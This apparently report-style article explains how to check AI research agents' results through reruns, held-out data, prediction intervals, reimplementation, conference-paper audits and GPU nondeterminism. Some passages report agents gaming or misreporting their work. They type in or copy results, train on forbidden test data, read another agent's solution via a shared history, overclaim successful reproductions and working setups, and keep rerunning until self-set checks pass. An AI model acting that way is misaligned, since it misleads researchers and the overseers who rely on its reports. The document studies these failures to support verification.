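*PAPERBENCHX* provides the clearest evidence that code can run successfully and still give wrong results. In it, ten agents each tried to reproduce results from 93 papers. Graders scored three parts of the work separately. *Modelling* covers the scientific model, its assumptions and its settings. *Execution* covers whether the simulations ran, converged where necessary and produced the required files. *Validation* covers whether the final results support the paper's claim. An attempt counts as a full reproduction if its overall score exceeds 90%. The table shows five of the agents and the average for all ten.

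| Agent's model | Modelling | Execution | Validation | Full reproductions (of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 72.72% | 69.35% | 52.76% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Opus 5 replaced it on tasks it refused) | 71.00% | 69.92% | 51.06% | 12 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 69.85% | 71.23% | 45.29% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.99% | 67.16% | 47.76% | 7 |
| HY3 | 36.83% | 40.59% | 19.67% | 2 |
| Average of all ten | 62.73% | 61.83% | 42.91% | 8 |

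Every agent scored lowest on validation. Of the 930 attempts, 304 scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of those were full reproductions. Validation was probably the main reason the other 251 fell short, since the 304 attempts averaged only 58.37% on it. It was not the only reason, because an attempt that scored 80% on modelling and execution lost points there too.

In one task, the agents had to simulate 39 variants of the design and alignment of an edge coupler, a structure that guides light from an optical fibre into a chip. The coupler should work about equally well for both polarisations of light. GPT-6-Astra earned full credit for execution but only 41.9% for validation. In one of its simulations, the coupling for one polarisation was just 0.0474, which would mean that less than 5% of the light got through. Claude Fable 5.1 also earned full execution credit,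 but one of its values was above the permitted range. Kimi K3 had the best modelling score on this task, 83.6%, but its simulation of the light's path through the coupler returned "not a number".

Another task concerned a smartphone with eight antennas. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5 both completed the simulations and matched several secondary results, such as how well the antennas were isolated from one another, but neither reproduced the main result, how little signal the antennas reflect at their operating frequency. GPT-6-Astra had defined a critical length as a parameter but never used it in the antenna's geometry.

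The graders could detect these errors because they had a published paper and an expert's reference results to compare with, neither of which exists for original research. If an agent had designed the coupler itself and reported a coupling of 0.0474, a rerun would have confirmed the figure.

### Coding errors in reproducible papers

Human researchers also publish code that runs and gives the reported numbers but contains mistakes. In an audit of 110 economics and political science journal articles, 85% were computationally reproducible and 26 articles had substantive coding errors. Singh and colleagues cite these figures in a World Bank post to argue for reviewing AI-written code, though the audit did not cover agents' work.

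The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who check social science, led an audit of articles published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 journals that require authors to share data and code. The audit appeared in *Nature* as *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). In some studies, the data contained many duplicate observations. In others, the code mislabelled who had received the treatment or used a different statistical model from the one in the article. Not every error changed a study's conclusions.

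These journals have unusually strict rules, so the share of reproducible articles is probably lower elsewhere. The number of articles found to have coding errors is probably too low even for this sample, because many authors had not shared their raw data or the code that cleaned it. The teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article, including time testing other ways to analyse the data. Few people will spend that long checking an agent's report.

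### Reading the code against the report

A reader who compares the code with the report can find a method that differs from the one described, a weak baseline, or a result that was typed in rather than computed. AI models can now do much of this reading, but they raise many false alarms. Shen and colleagues compared three automated readers, all running on GPT-5.4. The counts below are calculated from their reported accuracy and recall.

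| Reader | Flagged, of 28 repositories with a conflict | Flagged, of 68 without |
|---|---|---|
| Method adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 | 66 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent, the researchers' own system | 23 | 16 |

The first reader found every conflict because it flagged nearly every repository. ReAgent was much more selective because it lists each claim in the report and then looks for the code behind it. It caught seven of the eight repositories whose numbers reproduced despite a conflict. A person would still have to examine 39 flagged repositories to find 23 real cases, and would miss another five that ReAgent didn't flag.

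False or trivial alarms may be an even bigger problem at scale. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun published economics code and compare the output with the articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 articles or their appendices (78%). It's unlikely that so many of the articles are seriously wrong, so someone has to work out which flags matter.

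The World Bank team's AI reviewer makes more than 60 checks of code and documentation. In a small package with three planted errors, it found all three, including a comment that didn't match how the code calculated standard errors. But the reviewer never runs code or opens data, so although it can warn that a command would discard records with duplicate identifiers, it can't tell whether the dataset contains any.

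Reading the session's records as well as the code can expose test data leakage and discarded attempts. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used AI auditors with access to a project's full history to prevent such leakage and detect forbidden downloads. The auditors were less accurate when they examined the records of two other systems, one of which had left its logs, code and results in an unstructured folder. What a reader can find therefore depends partly on how well the agent kept its records.

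### Changing an input

A checker can also change something that should affect the result, run the code again and see whether the output changes. If GPT-6-Astra's smartphone antenna had been an original design, changing the unused length would have exposed the mistake, because the simulated signal would have stayed exactly the same. A result typed directly into the script wouldn't change either. Yue and colleagues' reviewing system used this approach when it gave the city-scene program two different instructions.

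The same idea can reveal some kinds of leakage. Suppose the checker reverses 20% of the test labels at random, so that some positive reviews count as negative and vice versa, and then repeats the training and the test. An honest model can't know which labels have changed. If it was right 92% of the time before, its new accuracy should be about

0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 75.2%

because it is still right on 92% of the unchanged labels, and the change turns its old mistakes into correct answers on the rest. If the accuracy stays well above 75%, the training code has probably used the test labels. With their mislabelled data, Luo and colleagues found that neither system had trained on the test data.

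This test misses the duplicate reviews from earlier. Their copies in the training data keep the correct labels, so the accuracy falls to about 75%, as it should. The checker therefore has to choose a change that suits the suspected fault and know how a sound program would respond to it. Each change also requires another run, although a shortened one is often enough. An output that changes can still be wrong, since a simulation with the wrong formula will also respond to a new length.

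Economists apply the same principle to choices in the analysis. In the audit of 110 articles, the teams tried reasonable alternatives, such as different control variables. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% remained significant and in the same direction, but only 45% did when the teams changed how they measured the outcome. Tests like these can show that a result depends on one favourable choice, even if the code contains no error.

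### Scoring on data the agent never saw

New data are the best test of a claim about how well a method will work in future, because the agent cannot memorise them or use them to select its best attempt. Askarbekuly and colleagues repeated the verse recognition experiment with a *held-out* test set. They hid 107 of the 258 recordings from the agents and scored the finished programs on them. They also told the agents about the hidden recordings, stopped printing the correct verses and isolated the runs from one another.

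The typed-in verse numbers disappeared, though nobody can tell which of the four changes was responsible. The scores the agents reported were still too optimistic. Two of Codex's three programs scored about 0.008 (lower is better) on the recordings it had worked with, but 0.087 and 0.079 on the hidden ones. Rerunning those programs on the original recordings would have confirmed the 0.008.

Holding back data leaves the agent with fewer examples to learn from, and it must be done carefully. In an early attempt, a Codex run used a shared version history to read a solution that another agent was still working on. The researchers then gave each run its own copy of the project, with no test data on the disk.

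A held-out set can also contain too few rare cases. Only two of the 107 hidden recordings contained something other than recitation, and a mistake on either one added 0.5 to the score, where lower is better. Codex's average was worse than Claude Code's because one Codex program made one such mistake. Without that part of the score, Codex did better (0.085 against 0.121). The test also becomes less useful with repeated use, because choosing the best of many programs on the hidden data is another form of selective reporting.

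Good results on new data don't show that the code uses the method in the paper, or that the baseline was fair. In many fields, researchers also can't get new data. For example, an economist can't produce another 30 years of a country's history.

### Writing the code again

Reimplementation exposes errors that the original code repeats on every run. The teams in the economics and political science audit rewrote an analysis in different statistical software in 23 cases. They found major differences in three cases and minor differences in ten. That rate is high, but the teams chose which analyses to rewrite, and some of the minor differences may come from the software rather than mistakes.

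Writing the code again used to take the most work of these checks, but agents can now do it, as Kohler and colleagues' study of social science papers shows. Schwartz and colleagues' workflow also includes trying a different implementation or algorithm for the original calculations. In 496 articles, the new version was more than ten times as fast as the original and about as accurate or better.

A new program can share some of the old one's faults. If it uses the same split into training and test data, the duplicate reviews will inflate its accuracy too. If the paper describes a weak baseline, a faithful reimplementation will include it. An AI model that writes both programs may also misread an ambiguous instruction the same way each time, so it is better to have a different model or a person write the second one.

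An agent that knows the checks in advance can write a submission to satisfy them. The checker should therefore freeze the submission before choosing which input to change or which new data to use, as with sampled seeds.

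## What follows when a rerun fails or gives a different number?

A rerun can give a different number by chance, and it can crash for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Before concluding that an agent's report is wrong, a checker needs to know how much the program's results normally vary. They also need to rule out faults in the machine, the data and their own work.

### Running one program twice, or writing it twice

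Results may differ slightly when a checker reruns the same training script, but they can differ much more when an agent repeats the whole task, because it writes a different program each time. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured both kinds of variation on one task.

Each agent received a working script that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The script uses XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. The agent could edit the script and run up to 40 experiments to improve the predictions. The researchers then ran the agent's final script and scored it on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the model gives a late flight a higher risk of delay than an on-time one, so guessing gives 0.5. The original script scored 0.7148.

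In the main experiment, three agent programs each worked with two language models. Each of the six pairings did the task 52 times with the same data, instructions, computing budget and type of machine. The scores of two attempts by the same pairing differed by 0.0147 on average. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. But when the researchers retrained a finished program from scratch, the new score was within about 0.0002 of the original in the cases they checked.

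So two attempts at the task differed about 70 times as much as two runs of one program. Suppose an agent reports 0.750 and the checker gets 0.735 by rerunning the submitted program. That gap is a strong sign that the code, data or software changed. It would be normal if the checker had instead asked the agent to do the task again, and the checker would learn almost nothing about the report from it.

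The 0.0002 figure is specific to this task. Neural networks usually vary more from run to run, so the checker has to measure the variation for each program.

### How far apart is too far?

Suppose an agent trains a neural network once and reports an accuracy of 84.2%. The script doesn't fix the random seed, so the checker can't repeat the exact run. The checker runs the script five times in a fresh environment and gets 83.1, 82.7, 83.6, 82.9 and 83.2, with a mean of 83.1 and a standard deviation of 0.34.

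To judge the report, the checker needs to know where one more ordinary run would probably land. A *95% prediction interval* gives a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time:

mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of reruns, and t is a multiplier from a standard statistical table. For five runs it is 2.776, which is larger than the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The calculation is

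83.1 ± 2.776 × 0.34 × √1.2 = 83.1 ± 1.03

so the interval runs from about 82.1 to 84.1, and the reported 84.2 falls just outside it.

Under the square root, the 1 accounts for random variation in the agent's run, and 1/n accounts for random variation in the checker's mean. Leaving out the 1 is an easy mistake, and it gives a confidence interval for the mean, from 82.7 to 83.5. A checker who used that range would reject about a third of honest single-run reports. The range also excludes one of the checker's own results, 83.6. If the agent had reported 84.2 as the average of five runs, the checker would need to replace the 1 with 1/5. The interval would then be 82.5 to 83.7, and the report would be well outside it.

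The table shows how much the interval for a single reported run depends on the number of reruns when the mean and standard deviation stay the same.

| Number of reruns | 95% prediction interval | Does it contain 84.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.8 to 88.4 | Yes |
| 3 | 81.4 to 84.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 82.1 to 84.1 | No |
| 10 | 82.3 to 83.9 | No |
| 20 | 82.4 to 83.8 | No |

Two reruns are nearly useless for judging whether a different number is due to normal variation, because they are too few to estimate how much the results vary. More reruns narrow the interval expected to contain a single run's result, but it can't become narrower than the natural variation of a single run.

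Even with a correct 95% interval, about one in 20 honestly reported numbers will fall outside it, so a paper that reports 40 numbers will have about two false alarms on average. One number just outside its interval is a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

### A high number without fabrication

The agent may have run the script several times and reported the best result, 84.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single new run would reach 84.2 or more about 2% of the time, and the best of ten runs would do so about 12% of the time. This can look innocent because nobody would have made up a number, but anyone who uses the method should expect about 83.1.

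Selection makes the reported number about six times as likely, but the probability is still only 12%. The checker should also consider other explanations, such as a different library version, an edit to the script after the run, or a different type of processor. The logs may help to distinguish between them. If they show ten runs and the agent reported only the highest result, selection is the obvious explanation. If they show a single run and record its seed, the checker can rerun the code with that seed. A result of 84.2 would confirm that the submitted code produced the number, though the checker's other runs would still show that the number was lucky.

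When an agent chooses the best of several *programs*, the advantage is more likely to reappear in a rerun. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that if a team made three attempts at the flight task and kept the best program that followed the rules, the median score on unseen flights would rise from 0.7412 to 0.7493. Rerunning the chosen program should give the higher score again, because the improvement is in the code.

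High scores still deserve extra scrutiny. Of the 312 programs in the main experiment, ten broke the rules about data, for example by training on labelled examples that the agent was supposed to use only for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring programs were among those ten, and rerunning them would presumably give the same scores.

A rerun can also give a different number because the data changed, even if the code is correct. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original script. If a submission downloads "the latest" version of a dataset, the checker may therefore get a much lower score from a correct program.

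### Why the tolerance has to come first

Once the checker has seen the rerun's result of 83.1, they can find a reasonable-sounding rule for accepting or rejecting the reported 84.2. The reported value fails under the prediction interval or a tolerance of half a percentage point, but passes under a tolerance of 2% of the reported value, because the two numbers differ by only 1.3%. A checker who expects the agent to be honest, or dishonest, may unknowingly choose the rule that confirms that expectation.

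The checker should therefore write down the rule before the rerun, including how many runs to do and which reported numbers to compare. If the rule uses a prediction interval, the checker can't know the limits in advance but can still fix the formula.

The right tolerance depends on the claim. If the agent says its method scores above 80%, a rerun at 83.1 supports the claim. If the agent says its method beats an older one by 84.2 to 83.5, a tolerance of 2% would be more than twice the claimed improvement. In that case, the checker should rerun both methods and compare the difference.

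*RECLAIM* fixes these choices before any agent starts work. For each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, it selects the experiment that needs the fewest resources and still supports the paper's central claim, then records the experiment's settings, metric, data, reported value and the score a successful run must reach. In one paper, about adapting a model that handles both images and text, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, so a good score on a different dataset doesn't reproduce the result.

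It is riskier to let the agent that does the work decide what counts as a match. Paper-replication, a workflow for coding agents, requires the agent to record each claim as a target and link it to the outputs that support it. The agent must also compare those outputs with the paper and pass a set of checks before it can finish. When its developers tried the workflow in 12 runs on four scientific machine learning papers, the agents matched all 158 targets they recorded.

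The agents could keep working until the checks passed, so their record of 158 out of 158 doesn't show how many claims would have passed under rules that someone else had set beforehand. They also replaced some intermediate runs before accepting the final ones. When run repeatedly on the same paper, they divided it into different targets and used different rules for accepting evidence. The records are still useful, since readers can see each comparison and disagree with it.

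### Finding where two runs part ways

A rerun can crash or give a number outside the tolerance because of a problem in the submission, such as a missing file, in the checker's environment, or in something outside both, such as a dataset that its owner has deleted. The person or agent doing the rerun may also have made a mistake. The error message often doesn't identify the cause. For example, "file not found" can mean that the agent never submitted the file or that the checker copied it to the wrong folder.

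Kohler and colleagues developed a systematic way to determine why results differ when an AI agent rewrites an analysis from scratch. Their agents received a description of each paper's methods, the original data and copies of the results tables. The numbers were removed from the tables because agents in early trials had often copied results they could see. For the three best agents, over 85% of the estimated effects had the same sign as the originals, and over 70% fell within the original 95% confidence intervals.

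The researchers then looked for the cause of each mismatch. A separate AI agent took every number that was more than 2% off and found the lines responsible for it in both the original and the new code. An AI auditor compared the documents that connected them and assigned the error to one of four types:

| What went wrong | Where the researchers place the fault |
|---|---|
| The original package lacks some of the data | The original work |
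| The paper's description is incomplete or contradicts its own code | The original work |
| The description given to the agent leaves out or distorts something in the paper | The AI system |
| The new code departs from the description | The AI system |

For example, suppose a paper says that it excludes small firms but doesn't give the threshold. The original code drops firms with fewer than 20 employees, and the agent drops those with fewer than 10. The paper's description is at fault because it left out the threshold. If the agent had been told the threshold was 20, the mistake would be the agent's.

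Most of the errors came from incomplete descriptions in the papers, and fewer came from agents misunderstanding or ignoring them. This conclusion is fairly credible because human checkers had already confirmed that all 48 papers were reproducible with their original code, so a mismatch was unlikely to come from published tables that the original code couldn't produce. However, the agent that explained the errors ran on GPT-5.4, which had also written some of the new code. If GPT-5.4 misread a description the first time, it might misread it again and attribute the error to the paper.

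An ordinary rerun uses the same code as the original run, so the checker has to compare intermediate values, such as the number of rows after data cleaning, the size of the training set and the model's error after the first few steps. If the agent's log shows 48,210 rows after cleaning and the rerun has 47,903, the cause lies in the data or the cleaning, and there is no point in studying the training code yet. Agents can make this comparison much easier by logging these values.

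### When the rerunner is at fault

Agents increasingly carry out reruns too, and they can fail. *RECLAIM* tested four AI agents, giving each one attempt at each of the 100 papers. The agents had whatever the papers' authors had released and enough GPU time for the chosen experiment. Only 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Even with the original code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced only 14 of 34 results. The test left out GPT, Claude and Gemini because of their cost, so stronger agents might well do better.

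A language model also read each attempt's records and labelled the outcome. It gave a failure label to one attempt that counted as successful, so the table shows 72 reproduced results instead of 73.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran a faithful experiment but missed the tolerance | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
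| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Tested the wrong model or other released file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Couldn't install or build the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

Most of these failures are weak evidence against the papers. If an agent tests the wrong model, for example, its result is not evidence against the paper's result. The 76 faithful experiments that missed the tolerance are the most likely to reflect real discrepancies, but even these are hard to interpret. The developers had no human reproduction of the papers on the same computing cluster, so they couldn't tell an agent's mistake from variation due to the random seed or the hardware.

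Some failures also had more than one cause. The cluster used Arm processors, and some software packages had no ready-made version for them. This stopped MiniMax-M2.7 on five papers whose authors had released everything. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same kind of problem, but on one paper it built the missing package from source and carried on. On another, it used an untested substitute, and the auditor rejected the result. The original code might have installed without trouble on a more common machine, and a more resourceful rerunner could sometimes get past the problem on this one.

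The unsuccessful attempts used an average of 29% of the GPU time available to them, so lack of computing time was rarely the obstacle. An agent that gives up after barely trying can make a result look irreproducible.

### Who checks the rerunner?

A rerunner's report needs checking for the same reason the original agent's does. In *RECLAIM*, another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits the agent's final report, treating its claims as unverified. It traces each number to the run that produced it and checks that the agent used the right data and settings. If the auditor can't settle a question from the logs, it writes its own scoring script and recalculates the result from the saved outputs, without repeating the experiment. If the agent copied the number from the paper or typed it into the code, the attempt scores zero.

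The agents' own verdicts were unreliable in both directions. Together they claimed 128 successful reproductions, but the auditor found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 when the auditor found ten, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 when the auditor found 27. Judged by the agents' reports alone, MiniMax-M2.7 would have ranked well above DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even though it reproduced fewer results.

Human graders also scored all 396 attempts that had started, without seeing the auditor's scores. They and the auditor agreed on which attempts had succeeded with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means that both picked exactly the same attempts. If the graders had counted 73 successes, as the auditor did, the two lists would have shared about 60. The auditor is therefore much better than the agents' self-assessments, but a single verdict can still be wrong.

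### An audit of 168 conference papers

In the summer of 2026, the press reported a much larger number of failed reruns. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes how a US company used AI agents to check all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Of these, 92 had at least five claims that the agents could check. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

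The company is SAI, co-founded by Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that SAI's product, SAI Review, downloads a paper's code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the results with the paper. SAI has a commercial interest in a low count because it helps advertise this service.

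The agents ran into many of the same faults that are common in agent-written code, including missing files, incomplete instructions and broken dependencies. In other cases, the code ran but gave different results. Four papers relied on AI models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments, however carefully the researchers packaged their code. An agent that calls a commercial language model in its experiments takes the same risk. If it saves every response it receives, a checker can at least repeat the rest of the analysis.

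Some discrepancies were more serious. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another paper had a table of scores from an AI judge, but the released code contained neither the judge nor any script that could produce the table.

These papers are mostly by human researchers, so the counts don't show how often AI agents report results that fail a rerun. They also don't show that most of the papers are wrong. 程 describes the 58 papers below the 40% mark as impossible to reproduce, but warns that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud. The 40% mark is only a chosen threshold, and some claims fell short because the agents hadn't fully tested them.

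Reproduction scores depend heavily on whether they include experiments that were not completed. 机器之心 reports a median score of 28% to 30%, depending on how many checkable claims a paper needed to be included. The median rose to between 42% and 50% after SAI excluded experiments that its system had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper, over $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive one, so a checker will often have to leave claims untested.

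机器之心 also gives the counts of 34 and eight as out of 105 papers, the number for which SAI completed a reproduction, instead of out of 92. The share of papers with over 80% reproduced is small either way (7.6% of 105 or 8.7% of 92), but the disagreement shows how easily the meaning of such a count can change with the total used.

### How rerunning agents' mistakes change the count

An agent's mistakes will usually make a set of papers look less reproducible than it is, because few of the ways to get a rerun wrong happen to give the reported number. The main exception is when the agent copies the reported number, so it helps to hide that number from the agent.

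Small error rates can have a large effect when a paper has to pass several tests. Suppose a paper makes ten claims, all of which are reproducible, and an agent wrongly fails each one 10% of the time. The paper will score above 80% only if the agent confirms at least nine claims, which happens about 74% of the time. If the agent's error rate is 30%, an audit of 100 such papers would score only about 15 of them above 80%.

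This calculation treats the errors as independent, but one package that won't install can block every claim in a paper, while another paper has no trouble. With errors clustered like this, more of the flawless papers would pass at the same overall error rate. SAI's count of eight could still be far too low, and nobody can correct it without knowing the error rate.

*RECLAIM* shows how much the reproduction rate an audit reports depends on the choice of agent. An audit of its 100 papers would have reported 27% of the results as reproduced with DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone, and 10% with MiniMax-M2.7 alone.

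Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a public challenge in the summer of 2026 in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 of the conference's papers over 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers and confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so if only one team had examined each of those, the verdict would have depended on which team it was.

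The participants also had limited resources. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 in GPU credit to each of the first 750 people who signed up, enough for ten hours on an H100 at the price *RECLAIM*'s developers used. An automated judge checked the participants' records, and *RECLAIM*'s developers note that the organisers themselves rechecked every claim a participant reported as false.

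Rechecking the accusations is a good rule for anyone who uses agents this way, because AI auditors' error rates vary. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI system compare papers with their code and then try to disprove its own findings. The system reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers. Eleven researchers examined 120 findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect, or 10% if trivial findings also count as errors.

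Another AI checker, which looked for mistakes in the papers themselves, did less well. According to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, human experts confirmed 263 of its 316 findings, or 83.2%. 程 reports the same accuracy for a checker based on GPT-5 and says it missed about 40% of real errors. Checking the findings by hand removes false positives but can't find errors the system missed, so neither kind of audit shows how common errors are.

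A checker can estimate the rerunning agent's own error rate by including some submissions that people have already reproduced, without telling the agent which ones. If the agent fails on three of ten known-good submissions, its failures on the others are weak evidence until someone has investigated them. A second agent, running on a different model, can also rerun the failed cases. If both agents stop at the same missing file, the problem is probably in the submission.

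A rerunner is less likely to make mistakes when the submission is well prepared. *RECLAIM* reports that recent models have nearly mastered *CORE-Bench*, where agents rerun released code known to work. In *RECLAIM* itself, 58 of the 73 successful attempts (79%) used the original authors' entry point, compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures (54%). If an agent submits a working reproduce.sh with its research, an ordinary program can do the rerun instead of another agent.

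## Why can a container not reproduce the hardware?

A container image holds only software, so a checker who runs the agent's image on another machine may be using different hardware. The same code may then fail to start, run out of memory or produce a different result.

### What the image contains and what the host supplies

Suppose an agent trains a small language model in a container on a server with eight GPUs. The image contains the training script, settings such as environment variables, Python, the neural network library PyTorch, and CUDA, Nvidia's libraries for computing on its GPUs. The host supplies everything in this table.

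| Supplied by the host | How a difference can stop the run | How a difference can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system kernel | An older kernel may lack a feature the program needs | Rarely does |
| GPU driver | It may be too old for the image's version of CUDA | Rarely, though some drivers compile part of the GPU code themselves |
| Processor family | Programs compiled for one family don't run on another | Mathematical libraries may round differently |
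| GPU model | Code compiled for one generation may not run on another | The GPU may add numbers in a different order |
| Memory | The program runs out of it | A smaller batch of examples changes the training |
| Number of GPUs | A script that requests eight stops if there are two | The total batch size may change |
| Links between GPUs | Communication fails, or is too slow for the time limit | The GPUs may combine their partial sums in a different order |

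GPU software often causes problems because part of it is in the image and part is on the host. The CUDA libraries in the image need the host's driver, the program that controls the GPU. If the driver is too old for those libraries, rebuilding the image from the same recipe won't help, and the checker has to update the driver or use another host.

A container image also depends on the type of processor it was built for. Most servers have x86 processors, and an image built for them contains instructions that an Arm processor can't execute. Someone has to rebuild it with an Arm version (labelled aarch64) of every compiled package. Some packages have no Arm version, which is why some of the builds in *RECLAIM* failed on its Nvidia GH200 machines.

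The number of GPUs can change a result without causing an error. If each of eight GPUs handles 32 examples at a time, the model learns from 256 examples per update. On two GPUs, the same script may use only 64 per update, so the model is updated four times as often in each pass through the data. The final accuracy could differ by much more than rounding would explain.

### From an installed package to a working experiment

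*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents can build an environment that runs research code. It used 44 recent machine learning projects that depend heavily on hardware, through features such as custom GPU code or training on several GPUs. Each agent started in a container on a host with two RTX 4090 GPUs and a working driver, and had to install PyTorch and everything else without changing the project's code.

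The researchers then ran a series of hidden checks. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among four agents, excluding projects where a check did not apply.

| Check | Projects | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The project's code runs on an ordinary processor | 29 | 51.7–58.6% |
| PyTorch can access the GPU | 44 | 79.5–93.2% |
| The project's code runs on one GPU | 43 | 41.9–48.8% |
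| The project's code runs on several GPUs | 32 | 34.4–37.5% |

The second check is the easiest because it doesn't run the project. Two of the agents made the GPU available in 41 of 44 projects, but got the code to run on it in only 18 and 21 of 43. Inspecting the installed packages was an equally poor guide, since Codex left the fewest imports unresolved (23.6%) but was the worst at making the GPU available.

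Many failures came from small pieces of GPU code that have to match the installed versions of PyTorch and CUDA. One project, Sapiens, uses a computer vision library called mmcv, which appeared to be installed but lacked a compiled part that training needed. Two agents each spent more than ten minutes on this project and built environments of over 11 gigabytes, and both failed because that part was missing.

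The agents also claimed that some capabilities worked when they did not. Three of them made 14 to 20 such claims each, often because the installation had finished without errors. Codex made only four, partly because it left uncertain answers blank.

These agents ran on models from about a year ago, such as GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models would probably do better. A research agent that reports a result has usually got its code running on its own machine, but the checker may face the same problems on a host with a different GPU or driver. The researchers used the smallest practical settings, so passing every check would not show that the full experiment fits on the machine.

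### Why the order of addition matters

Once the code runs, the hardware can still affect the numbers. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Near 10¹⁶, this format can represent only even numbers, so the 10¹⁶ + 1 in the first line rounds back to 10¹⁶.

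Language models often use a much coarser format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078125. If 1 comes first, the sum rounds back to 1 after each small number is added. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

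Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large matrices, and each number in the output can be a sum of thousands of products. To save time, a GPU divides such a sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the results. The program that does this is called a *GPU kernel* and is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. Nvidia's libraries contain many GPU kernels for the same multiplication and choose one based on the GPU model and the size of the matrices.

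The fastest way to divide up a matrix multiplication depends on the GPU. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) searched for the fastest way to divide up nine typical multiplications on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. They found the same way on all three GPUs for only three of the multiplications. Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that do most matrix multiplication, also round in undocumented ways that differ between generations, so two GPUs can give different results even if they divide the sum identically.

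Batch size has a similar effect on a single GPU. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gives exactly the same result each time. But a row of the matrix can give a different result when the GPU processes it alone than when it processes 2,048 rows together. A language model server groups requests from different users, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The same article reports that sending one prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different texts.

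### How a rounding difference changes a whole text

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Under *greedy decoding*, it always takes the most probable token, so there is no deliberate randomness. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With another setup, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The model then continues from a different word, and the two texts can become very different.

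Even if such a change is unlikely at any one token, it becomes likely over a long text. If each token has a probability *p* of changing and the text has *L* tokens, the chance of at least one change is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

Cooper and colleagues' measurements imply that *p*, the chance of a difference at each token, is roughly 0.003 when the same model runs in BF16 on two different GPUs. The chance that the two texts differ is then about 26% after 100 tokens and 95% after 1,000. This calculation treats the tokens as independent, but a similar one by the researchers came reasonably close to the rates they observed.

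### How far results differ between GPUs

Cooper and colleagues ran three language models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs with the same software, prompts, seeds and batch size. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least two of the GPUs produced different text under greedy decoding in BF16.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Harder competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
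|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 88.86% | 93.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.64% | 79.60% | 86.67% | 30.81% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.81% | 83.60% | 100% | 99.49% |

Changing the hardware or batch size can change the text a model generates, but scores vary less because different texts often lead to the same answer. Yuan and colleagues tested models in 12 setups, combining two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, produced different texts across setups on over 90% of the MATH500 problems, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one percentage point.

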